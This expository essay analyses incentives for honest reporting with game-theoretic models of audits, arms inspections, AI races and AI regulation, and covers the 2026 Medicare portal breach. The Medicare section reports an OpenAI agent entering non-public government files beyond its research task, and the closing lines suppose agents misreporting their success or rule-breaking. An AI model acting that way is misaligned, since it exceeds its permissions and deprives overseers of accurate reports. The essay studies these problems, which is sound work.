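NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in confidential reports of errors and hazards, and NASA removes their names. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will generally waive a fine or licence suspension for someone who reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and is not available to people with a recent record of violations.

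NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System doesn't protect people who report deliberate violations. This largely prevents people from breaking a rule with the plan of escaping the penalty by confessing, because nobody plans an inadvertent error. The system has received well over a million reports, which NASA uses to warn the industry about hazards, so many people will report their own mistakes when they are protected from the consequences. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't reveal how often such mistakes happen. Nor does it measure how many accidents the warnings have prevented.

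### Checking the auditor

An auditor's findings are also reports, and the auditor may have its own reasons to misreport. It may also do too little work, since others can rarely see how carefully it looked. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models an auditor that chooses how much effort to put into examining a firm and suffers a loss if someone later shows that it approved a bad one. After a clean report, a stakeholder such as an investor can pay to verify the firm's condition.

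Suppose that one firm in five is bad and that the auditor loses 100 if it is found to have approved one. Detecting a share e of bad firms costs the auditor 20e². If the stakeholder verifies every clean report, the auditor does best by detecting half of the bad firms. If the stakeholder verifies half of the clean reports, the auditor detects a quarter of the bad firms, and if the stakeholder verifies none, the auditor makes no effort. But the more thorough the auditor is, the less reason the stakeholder has to verify its work. This is the inspection game again, with the stakeholder inspecting the auditor, so *Audit the Auditors* compares a stakeholder who commits to a level of verification in advance with one who decides later.

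The auditor in that model may be lazy, but it truthfully reports whatever it finds. A real auditor may have reason to hide its findings, particularly if the firm it audits chooses and pays it. The condition for honest reports applies to the auditor as well. If it would gain 10 in future fees by approving a bad firm undetected and lose 40 if exposed, the chance of exposure has to be at least 20% to keep it honest.

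Paying auditors for each violation they find gives them an interest in having liars to catch, even though a higher reward B reduces lying in the inspection game. Suppose the auditor receives 20 for each catch, bears none of the damage from lies and can announce its audit rate. With the earlier numbers, if it audited 40% of reports, everyone would be honest and it would lose 0.8 per report. If it audited 39%, everyone would lie and it would earn about 3.1 per report. It would also have reason to report violations that did not happen, unless someone checked those reports too.

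Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a way to reduce these conflicts of interest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully and falsely declared far fewer plants compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced most of these changes together, the experiment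 can't show how much of the improvement came from the repeat measurements and how much from no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors.

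## When better information makes the outcome worse

Sometimes peace or safety depends on one side not knowing something, and then an accurate report can do more harm than silence. Most of the remedies so far, including audits like those in Gujarat, are instead based on the assumption that parties do better when they know more about each other.

### A country that may be armed

Baliga and Sjöström show this with a model of arms inspections. A small country invests in a weapons programme that may or may not succeed. A large power can see how much the small country invests, but only the small country knows the result. It can prove the result by displaying its weapons or by letting inspectors confirm that it has none. The large power then decides whether to attack.

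The large power is one of two types, and the small country doesn't know which. A *fearful* power wants peace but worries that the weapons will reach terrorists. Suppose it loses 10 if it leaves an armed country alone, and 6 if it attacks. It then attacks only if the chance that the country is armed exceeds 0.6. A *greedy* power wants the country's natural resources. Suppose it gains 3 by attacking an unarmed country and loses 7 by attacking an armed one. It then attacks only if the chance that the country is armed is below 0.3.

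If the small country invests just enough for a 30% chance of arming itself and keeps the result secret, neither a fearful power nor a greedy one attacks. If compulsory inspections reveal the result, a fearful power attacks an armed country and a greedy power attacks an unarmed one, so war follows half the time when the two types are equally likely.

The small country can keep its secret here because it is unsure whether the large power is fearful or greedy. If it knew that the power was fearful, it would prove that it was unarmed whenever it could, so silence would reveal that it had weapons. If it knew that the power was greedy, it would display any weapons it had, so silence would reveal that it had none. When it doesn't know, it has a reason to stay silent whether or not it is armed.

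At first, inspections hurt only the small country. The greedy power now attacks only when it is safe, which raises its average payoff from 0 to 2.1, while the fearful power's average loss falls from 3 to 1.8. But the small country may respond by arming. Suppose three in four large powers are greedy. Under inspections, an unarmed country then faces a 75% chance of attack and an armed one 25%. If the small country raises its programme's chance of success to 90%, it is still attacked 30% of the time, and the large power's average loss is 1.13, compared with 0.75 under secrecy. Both sides would have done better without inspections. If most large powers were fearful, inspections would encourage the small country to disarm instead.

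*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) therefore describes secrecy as a substitute for weapons, though one that can also lead to harmful mistakes. Secrecy does not always protect the small country. It works in the example because any chance between 0.3 and 0.6 that the country has weapons deters the greedy power without provoking the fearful one. If the greedy power attacked whenever the chance was below 0.6, and the fearful one whenever it was above 0.3, at least one of them would attack whatever the chance was.

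### Racing against a rival of known strength

In a race to develop a technology, information about the competitors' strength affects how hard they push. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI system.

Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's system works, and 0 after a disaster. The *enmity* e runs from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

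Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It will accept losing only if es ≤ Δ, so the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/e to win, which means taking large risks when its lead is narrow.

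If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, and only weak teams take large risks. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose μ/(2e), again up to 1. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither knows any | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 0% | 20% | 90% |
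| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the evenly matched teams reckless and lets the mismatched ones relax. Which effect is larger on average depends on e and μ:

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Neither knows any | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
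| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. Teams that know only their own capability then cause a disaster mainly when both are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². Teams that know both capabilities cause a disaster when their capabilities are close, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/μ. With less enmity, a team that knows it is behind has less reason to fight for the lead. When enmity e is 0.5, knowing the rival's capability lowers the risk if μ is below 5/3.

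Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases, but it would be hard to arrange because teams learn about their own abilities as they work. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share what they know when enmity is low and capability matters little, and otherwise keep it to themselves. They also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust teams would need to agree to slow down.

### When luck also decides the winner

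In that model, the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two countries race for a dangerous military technology, with the same choices and payoffs as before, but a country that leads by d in score wins only with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60% chance of winning when m is 4, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. The earlier model is the case where m is infinite.

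Decisiveness can rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer extra effort would bring a country to building one. American, German and Soviet scientists were then still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and greatly increased its spending.

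As before, disclosure has two opposing effects. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, and countries that learn they are close cut back on safety. Suppose that enmity is 1 and two countries know that they are equally capable. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. The extra chance is worth mεs/4, but the cut also costs it ε/2, because it wins half the time and its system is then less safe. These balance at s = 2/m, so the risk of disaster is 50% when m is 4 and 80% when m is 10. When m is 2 or less, both countries choose complete safety. The same reasoning gives the risk for countries that are further apart:

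| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 4 | m = 10 | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 0% |

Luck makes races between equals safer because cutting corners gains them less. It makes very uneven races more dangerous because the weaker country, which has taken fewer precautions, sometimes wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, for μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. They conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, while secrecy is safer near the end.

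This reversal appears to come from a faulty formula. If every country had the same capability, private and public knowledge would amount to the same thing, so the safety level should be the same in both cases. With full enmity it should be 2/m, but the paper's formula for private knowledge gives about 1.4/m. The formula is correct when m is infinite, but it overstates the danger of private knowledge when luck matters. Calculating each country's best choice directly, for the paper's own values of μ and enmity, gives these approximate risks:

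| | Neither knows any | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 24% | 31% |
| Higher score always wins | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Disclosure therefore still increases the danger at m = 4, whereas the paper finds that it reduces the danger there. Both opposing effects exist, but the clearest case for openness in these models comes from low enmity, not luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer historical examples. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built up its own force quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information might have slowed this race. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union also publicly launched the first satellite,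 Sputnik, and this accurate demonstration of strength made the United States speed up its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate both effects, but they can't show which is more common.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors in Baliga and Sjöström's model learn only whether a country is armed. Real inspectors may also learn where its air defences are weak, or meet officials willing to spy for them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would do better by attacking.

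Suppose a country gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. By the audit formula in the previous section, deterring it requires a detection rate of at least 0.6. Suppose the agreement is worth 5 to the inspecting country, but inspections with a detection rate of z also reveal enough for that country to gain 50z − 20 by attacking. It keeps the agreement only if z is at most 0.5, so no level of inspection meets both conditions. If inspections detected cheating just as well but revealed half as much information useful for an attack, the gain from attacking would be 25z − 20, and any detection rate of 0.6 or more would work.

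Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections don't help an attacker at all, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The obstacle to agreement is therefore a commitment problem like Powell's, because the inspecting country can't commit to not using what it learns in an attack.

The main example is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It could have shown that they were suspended by admitting inspectors everywhere. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The security office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons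 work. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved these places. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether letting inspectors in would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons. The unravelling argument supports this inference, but only when a party with nothing to hide loses nothing by showing it.

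Baliga and Sjöström suggest a different motive, using Iraq as an example of a country that hid its lack of weapons to keep its enemies unsure. Coe and Vaynman cite a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz that found ample evidence against the common version of this account, in which Saddam wanted to deter Iran, and no evidence for it. Iraq is therefore better evidence that inspections can endanger a country than it is for Baliga and Sjöström's model. Coe and Vaynman also claim that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war, but this is harder to establish because it depends on what American leaders would have done with the results.

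The same conflict limited arms control between the world wars. The great powers agreed on limits for large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, partly because Britain opposed inspections. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and a minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of help against Germany, and inspections would have shown that Britain could hardly keep it.

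Better-designed inspections can ease the conflict. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to look for intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was banned but revealed no technical details of permitted missiles. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Each accepted that the other could hide some violations, because the inspections only had to make cheating not worth the risk.

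Another option is a third party that has full access and reports only whether a country is complying. Both sides have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret, which the infiltrated teams in Iraq failed to do.

Much of Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from what officials said about the dangers of inspection, and officials can misreport those dangers. Soviet political leaders eventually concluded that their military opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. This conclusion helped make the 1987 treaty possible, so part of the obstacle had been the military's false reports to its own leaders. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make rivals more willing to sign arms control agreements.

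### Conduct, strength and intentions

The models most strongly support information about *conduct*, because partners can respond to cheating only once they know about it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that have agreed to slow their research but see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. In the two race models above, there is no agreement and each side chooses its safety level once, so what a country learns about its rival can only change how hard it competes. Even in the inspection model, where secrecy keeps the peace, the large power sees what the small country invests.

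Information about relative strength can do harm or good. A greedy power can use it to decide when to attack, and it makes evenly matched rivals reckless. But in Fearon's example of failed bargaining, if a government could prove how little it would lose by fighting, it would get a better offer and the two sides would avoid a war.

Information about *intentions* can also do harm, even though it would have helped the conditional cooperators in the worked example, who failed to cooperate only because they couldn't recognise each other. In the inspection model, suppose the small country has run its programme, with a 30% chance of success, and then learns which type of power it faces. If the power is fearful, an unarmed country proves that it is unarmed, so the power attacks if the country stays silent, which happens 30% of the time. If the power is greedy, an armed country displays its weapons,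 so the power attacks if it sees none, which happens 70% of the time. With equally likely types, war follows half the time, just as it did under compulsory inspections. If the country had known the power's type before investing, it could at least have avoided arming against a fearful one.

Information about what each party stands to gain can also help trade in one setting and hurt it in another. When a seller and a buyer have nobody else to deal with and the seller can see what the buyer would pay, the seller charges exactly that whenever it covers the cost, so they never miss a worthwhile trade. If the seller can't see it, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some gains must be lost. *When Less Information is Good for Efficiency* studies a large market where buyers and sellers meet at random, and finds that trade is inefficient when sellers can see buyers' valuations. One possible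 reason is that a seller who can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay has more to gain by turning some away and waiting for one who would pay more.

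## Reports between AI developers, regulators and users

Outsiders who deal with AI developers mostly need information about conduct, such as which safety tests a developer ran, what the tests found and what has gone wrong since. Most of it comes from the developers themselves. Auditors and regulators check some of it and then make reports of their own. Each party has something to gain by shading what it says:

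| Who reports | To whom | About what | Gain from shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Regulators, users | Capabilities, test results, incidents | Earlier release, fewer restrictions, less blame |
| Auditor | Regulators, the public | The developer's conduct | Less work, repeat business |
| Regulator | Government, users | Its own diligence | Lower costs, a better reputation |

A developer may even overstate its system's capabilities when selling to customers while understating them to regulators to avoid restrictions.

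### Copying whatever pays

Four recent models of these relationships use *evolutionary game theory*, which doesn't assume that parties work out each other's best choices. Each member of a population follows a fixed strategy and now and then compares its earnings with those of another member. In most of these models, the chance that it copies the other is

1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more the other earns and β measures how strongly earnings influence copying. If β is 0.1 and the gap is 4, the chance is 60%. Occasionally someone also tries a strategy at random. The model's result is the share of time that the populations spend in each state over the long run. A version for infinitely large populations lets each strategy's share grow in proportion to its advantage in earnings.

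The random trials matter because they let a strategy return after it has died out, which was impossible in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations. Copying is also a more natural way to describe how millions of users behave than how a handful of leading developers do, since those developers have the resources to plan ahead. All four models share an author, The Anh Han of Teesside University, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

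### Regulators who cut corners

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system. A safe system gives them a payoff of 4, while an unsafe one may give them less or harm them. Developers gain when users adopt, but they lose 0.5 by making a system safe and 1.5 if a diligent regulator catches them selling an unsafe one. Regulators receive funding whenever users adopt, and they lose 0.5 by being diligent.

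In the basic version, regulators get the same funding whether or not they do their job, so those who neglect it always earn more and the others copy them. Developers then neglect safety, and users adopt AI systems only if even unsafe ones benefit them. Raising the penalty for developers changes nothing, because nobody enforces it.

One remedy is to reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose the reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of imposing the penalty. If all users adopt, regulators do better by being diligent when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators are diligent (0.5/1.5 in both cases). This is the inspection game again, except that the two shares circle around a third without settling. As before, a heavier penalty for developers would make regulators less diligent and leave the average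 share of unsafe developers unchanged.

The model's equations imply that users keep adopting through these cycles as long as an unsafe system does less than twice as much harm as a safe one does good. But if unsafe systems do any net harm, a population that starts with too little trust can also end up with no adoption, leaving regulators with nobody to catch and developers with no customers to lose. The paper also wrongly describes a state with safe developers and idle regulators as stable, because any developer in that state would save 0.5 by building an unsafe system.

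The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, so that a regulator's funding depends on its diligence. With funding of 4, diligence becomes the better choice for regulators once about one user in seven does this, even if every developer is unsafe and regulators get no reward for catching them. If all users do it, the safe outcome lasts as long as regulators' funding exceeds the cost of diligence and the penalty for unsafe developers exceeds the cost of safety. When Alalawi and colleagues raise the cost of diligence to 5, above the funding, regulation collapses. Users who insist on a good regulator then go without AI, even where an unsafe system would have benefited them.

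This second remedy relies on reputations that are accurate, public and free to look up. The model also leaves out users who adopt without checking them, although once every regulator is diligent, such users would do just as well as those who check.

### What to pay a private regulator for

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal called a regulatory market, in which governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. In the model, a good regulator spends 1 unit more than a cheap one and detects unsafe work 60% of the time, while a cheap one detects nothing. Companies can see which kind they have before they decide how safe to be.

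The government can pay a *bounty* for each unsafe company caught. Or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from any that let an unsafe company through, which Bova and colleagues call a *vigilant incentive*. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: cheap regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: cheap regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
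| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, which is the most important, the regulator is good enough to deter companies, so it never catches any and never collects a bounty, however large. Under the vigilant incentive it is still paid, and the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of 1.

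The simulations make bounties look somewhat worse than this argument requires. They use a bounty of 1.2, but attracting good regulators would take about 1.67 even when every company is unsafe. A larger bounty would probably produce cycles like those of Alalawi and colleagues. The vigilant incentive isn't perfect either, because the cheap regulator earns more in the first row, where companies are safe regardless. Regulators can therefore become complacent, and unsafe companies can return.

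The scheme also assumes that the government finds out whenever a regulator misses something. If it discovers only a fraction q of the misses, the payment has to exceed 1/q. A government that discovers one miss in ten would have to pay more than 10 to make a regulator spend an extra 1. Bova and colleagues accept that a regulatory market needs a capable government monitor, so the market reduces the government's work, but the government still has to do its own checks.

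### Users who read the news

Where formal regulation is missing, the press may do part of a regulator's job. After the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts contained clauses stopping departing employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed the clauses. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, use this example to motivate a model with no regulator.

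Users gain 0.4 from a safe product and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one. Developers gain 0.4 from each adoption and pay 0.1 for safety. A user can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a careless news outlet whose advice is right 50% of the time, or pay 0.05 to follow a careful one that is right 90% of the time.

With these numbers, developers do better by being safe when more than 31% of users follow the careful outlet. If the outlet were right only 70% of the time, that threshold would be 63%. Paying for the careful outlet is users' best choice only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range they do better to adopt nothing, and above it they do better to adopt everything. Once nearly all developers are safe, users therefore stop reading the outlet. Developers then start neglecting safety, which makes reading worthwhile again.

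The starting point can determine whether this cycle begins. With a safety cost of 0.2, populations in which half the developers start out safe keep cycling, while those that start at 45% end with unsafe products that nobody adopts. In a search of more than a million starting points with another set of costs, 38.6% led to this outcome. But in simulations of 100 users and 50 developers, random trials repeatedly moved the populations out of this state, so it may be less permanent than the equations imply.

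Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assume that the careful outlet makes random errors but is not biased, and that each user follows only one source. Users would learn much less from an outlet that always praised or always condemned developers.

### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. Each round of use is worth 4 to the developer and, if the system is safe, 4 to the user. The user loses 0.8 if the system is unsafe, and making it safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5. Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and some check every round and stop using it as soon as it proves unsafe. Others check every round until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, and then check only a quarter of the time.

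Suppose regulators penalise unsafe systems by only 0.1 per round of use. A developer earns 3.9 per round by selling an unsafe system to a user who never checks, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. But a user who checks will use the unsafe system only once in ten rounds, so the developer earns an average of 0.39 per round. Safe systems therefore become more profitable once more than about 11% of users check, even though the penalty is far below the cost of safety.

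The difficulty is that each user would rather leave the checking to others. If a check costs k, checking every round beats adopting blindly only when the share of unsafe developers is above k/0.72:

| Cost of each check | Unsafe developers needed before checking pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | checking never pays |

The simulations followed this pattern. When the cost of checking was low, developers became safe and stayed safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at 1, developers became unsafe and users left. When Bashir and colleagues had users and developers learn from their own trial and error instead of copying others, cooperation survived at higher checking costs, particularly if the learners kept experimenting. In one setting, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. The cost at which trust breaks down therefore depends heavily on the model's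 assumptions about how people learn.

If the penalty is above 0.5, developers stay safe even when nobody checks. Bashir and colleagues still conclude that regulation alone is not enough, but in their model this is true mainly of a market that has already lost its users. The penalty applies only to systems that people use, so a developer without customers has no reason to pay for safety, and users have no reason to come back. The model also assumes that the penalty is certain. By the audit formula, if regulators catch unsafe developers only 10% of the time, the penalty has to be above 5. The chance of being caught depends on how diligent the regulators are, which is the problem Alalawi and colleagues started from.

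These models use illustrative numbers that nobody has fitted to the behaviour of actual companies, and Alalawi and colleagues call for tests against real-world evidence. The developers in the models make no reports. Others observe their actions with varying accuracy, so the models show what makes observation worthwhile but not what makes a developer's own report credible. In most of the models, the threat of losing users keeps developers acting safely, but that threat does little when the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

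### Late notice of the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of a test. The portal held no patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Nobody outside OpenAI was using the model, so no customers could leave over the incident, and the Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened.

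Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* to reconstruct most of what followed:

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
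| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the report is right | 87 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States.

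The evidence suggests that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days. It found the breach during a review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The 29-day delay that followed is harder to explain. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary hearing that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Both explanations are plausible, but a company trying to put off bad publicity could have given them too.

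On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. It also published six reports, which did not include the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. The public therefore learned first about the cases that affected no one outside OpenAI.

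Services Australia was slow to respond. The minister responsible said that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. As earlier sections explained, people who receive many false reports trust a true one no more than the rest. OpenAI could have avoided this by calling a senior official, which is harder for a hoaxer to do.

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports what changed afterwards. Kwon told the hearing on 6 October that OpenAI now monitors models in real time while it tests them, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI will also notify those affected before it fully understands what happened. This is a large improvement, though the evidence is only one case. Notices sent this early will include more false alarms. If every developer adopts this practice, agencies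 will need enough staff to read all the notices, or they will start to discount these notices too.

### Should the law require disclosure?

Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure of incidents because it would set clear expectations. Australia set up a taskforce to review the breach, and Information Age reports that the government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders don't know which developers have had incidents, so they can't infer an incident from silence. A developer that reports one can therefore look worse than a rival that had several and said nothing, or never looked for any. At the same hearing, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. This may well be true, but Australia had no quick way to check it. A legal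 duty to report, with penalties for false statements, would give such a claim more weight and hold honest developers and their rivals to the same rule.

A deadline alone would have helped only partly. Had the law required notice within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. Of the other 57 of the 83 days, 3 are the time the deadline allows, and 54 passed before OpenAI had documented the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer no reason to look sooner, and may even give it a reason not to look. If an incident has a 10% chance of coming out some other way, and the developer would then lose 40, staying ignorant means an average loss of 4. If the developer would lose more than that by reporting the incident, through fines and bad publicity, and is purely self-interested, it is better off without a review.

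The risk of penalties can also discourage developers from writing down what they know. Suppose a frank internal analysis of an incident is worth 3 to a developer because it helps prevent the next one. If there is a 20% chance that investigators will obtain the analysis and that it will add 20 to the penalty, writing it adds 4 to the expected penalty. That is more than the analysis is worth, so the developer will discuss the incident by telephone or not at all. The developer's own engineers then lack a record they needed and that regulators might have used.

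The Medicare documents expose governments to this problem too. They include almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages, some of which show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Publishing them let the public see the government's delays, but it also gives officials a reason to write less next time.

The Medicare case alone can't show how large the effects of these incentives are. The arguments favour a duty to disclose the facts of an incident, such as what happened, when, and who was affected, combined with some protection for the developer's own analysis of the causes. NASA's aviation reporting system, described earlier, protects people who report honest mistakes in a similar way. The protection must not cover the facts, or developers would put anything awkward into the analysis to avoid disclosing it. The law would also have to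 require developers to make a reasonable effort to look for problems, since leniency for reporting doesn't help with problems that nobody has looked for.

### Audits, embedded evaluators and a voluntary accord

Illinois will require independent audits of AI developers from 2028. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the value of these audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone rechecks their work. The model by Bova and colleagues also implies that auditors should not earn more for finding violations than for preventing them, and that someone has to discover the violations they miss.

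Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. An evaluator who can see tests as they happen doesn't have to rely on the developer's summary, and could notice an incident the developer hadn't yet looked for. That addresses the 54 days, which reporting deadlines don't. But evaluators who need the company's permission to stay have a reason to keep on good terms with it, and the confidentiality they must accept to be admitted limits what they can tell others. Their findings will be more credible if the company can't dismiss the evaluators or decide what they publish.

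The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so the penalty in the audit formula is mainly lost reputation, which a company would suffer only if someone discovered the breach. Such an accord can still help conditional cooperators coordinate, but opportunists would sign it too.

### Verifying agreements between countries

Countries that agree to limit dangerous AI work will also depend on each other's reports, with no court to punish false ones. Alalawi and colleagues point out that large amounts of computing hardware are much easier to monitor, track and limit than software, data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An inspector can see a large data centre and measure its electricity use. But to learn whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers, the inspector needs to know more about what the machines are computing, which may reveal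 commercial or military secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in arms control.

False alarms make verification harder when there are many sites. Suppose inspectors remotely check 100 data centres, and the check wrongly flags a compliant one 1% of the time. They would flag at least one compliant site in 63% of rounds. If every alarm led to an accusation, the agreement would probably not last long.

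A second, more intrusive inspection of flagged sites would reduce false accusations. If its errors are independent of the first check's and equally rare, the chance of a false accusation falls to about 1% per round, and on average only one innocent site in 100 has to undergo the second inspection. However, requiring both checks to find a violation means that more violations are missed. If each check catches 80% of violations, the two together catch 64%. This is enough to deter a country that keeps its gains from cheating even when caught, as long as the gain is less than 0.64 times the penalty. The figures are invented, but any real scheme would face the same trade-off between exposing secrets, accusing innocent countries and missing violations.

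An agreement can also be designed to need less checking. *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency) models a race between a leader and a laggard to develop technologies that put everyone at risk. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries with it. A promise of payment might not work, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume the race. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume it, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

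Such a bargain doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly. But when being first is very valuable, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. Both sides therefore need a fairly good idea of the gap, and each has reasons to misstate its own position.

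## Reports that AI systems give about themselves

Developers also rely on an AI system's own reports for much of what they know about its work. An AI agent may report how likely it is to complete a task, whether it succeeded, and whether it broke any rules. If its instructions or training reward it for being believed, it has the same reason to misreport as a manager who wants a larger budget.

### A fee for sounding confident

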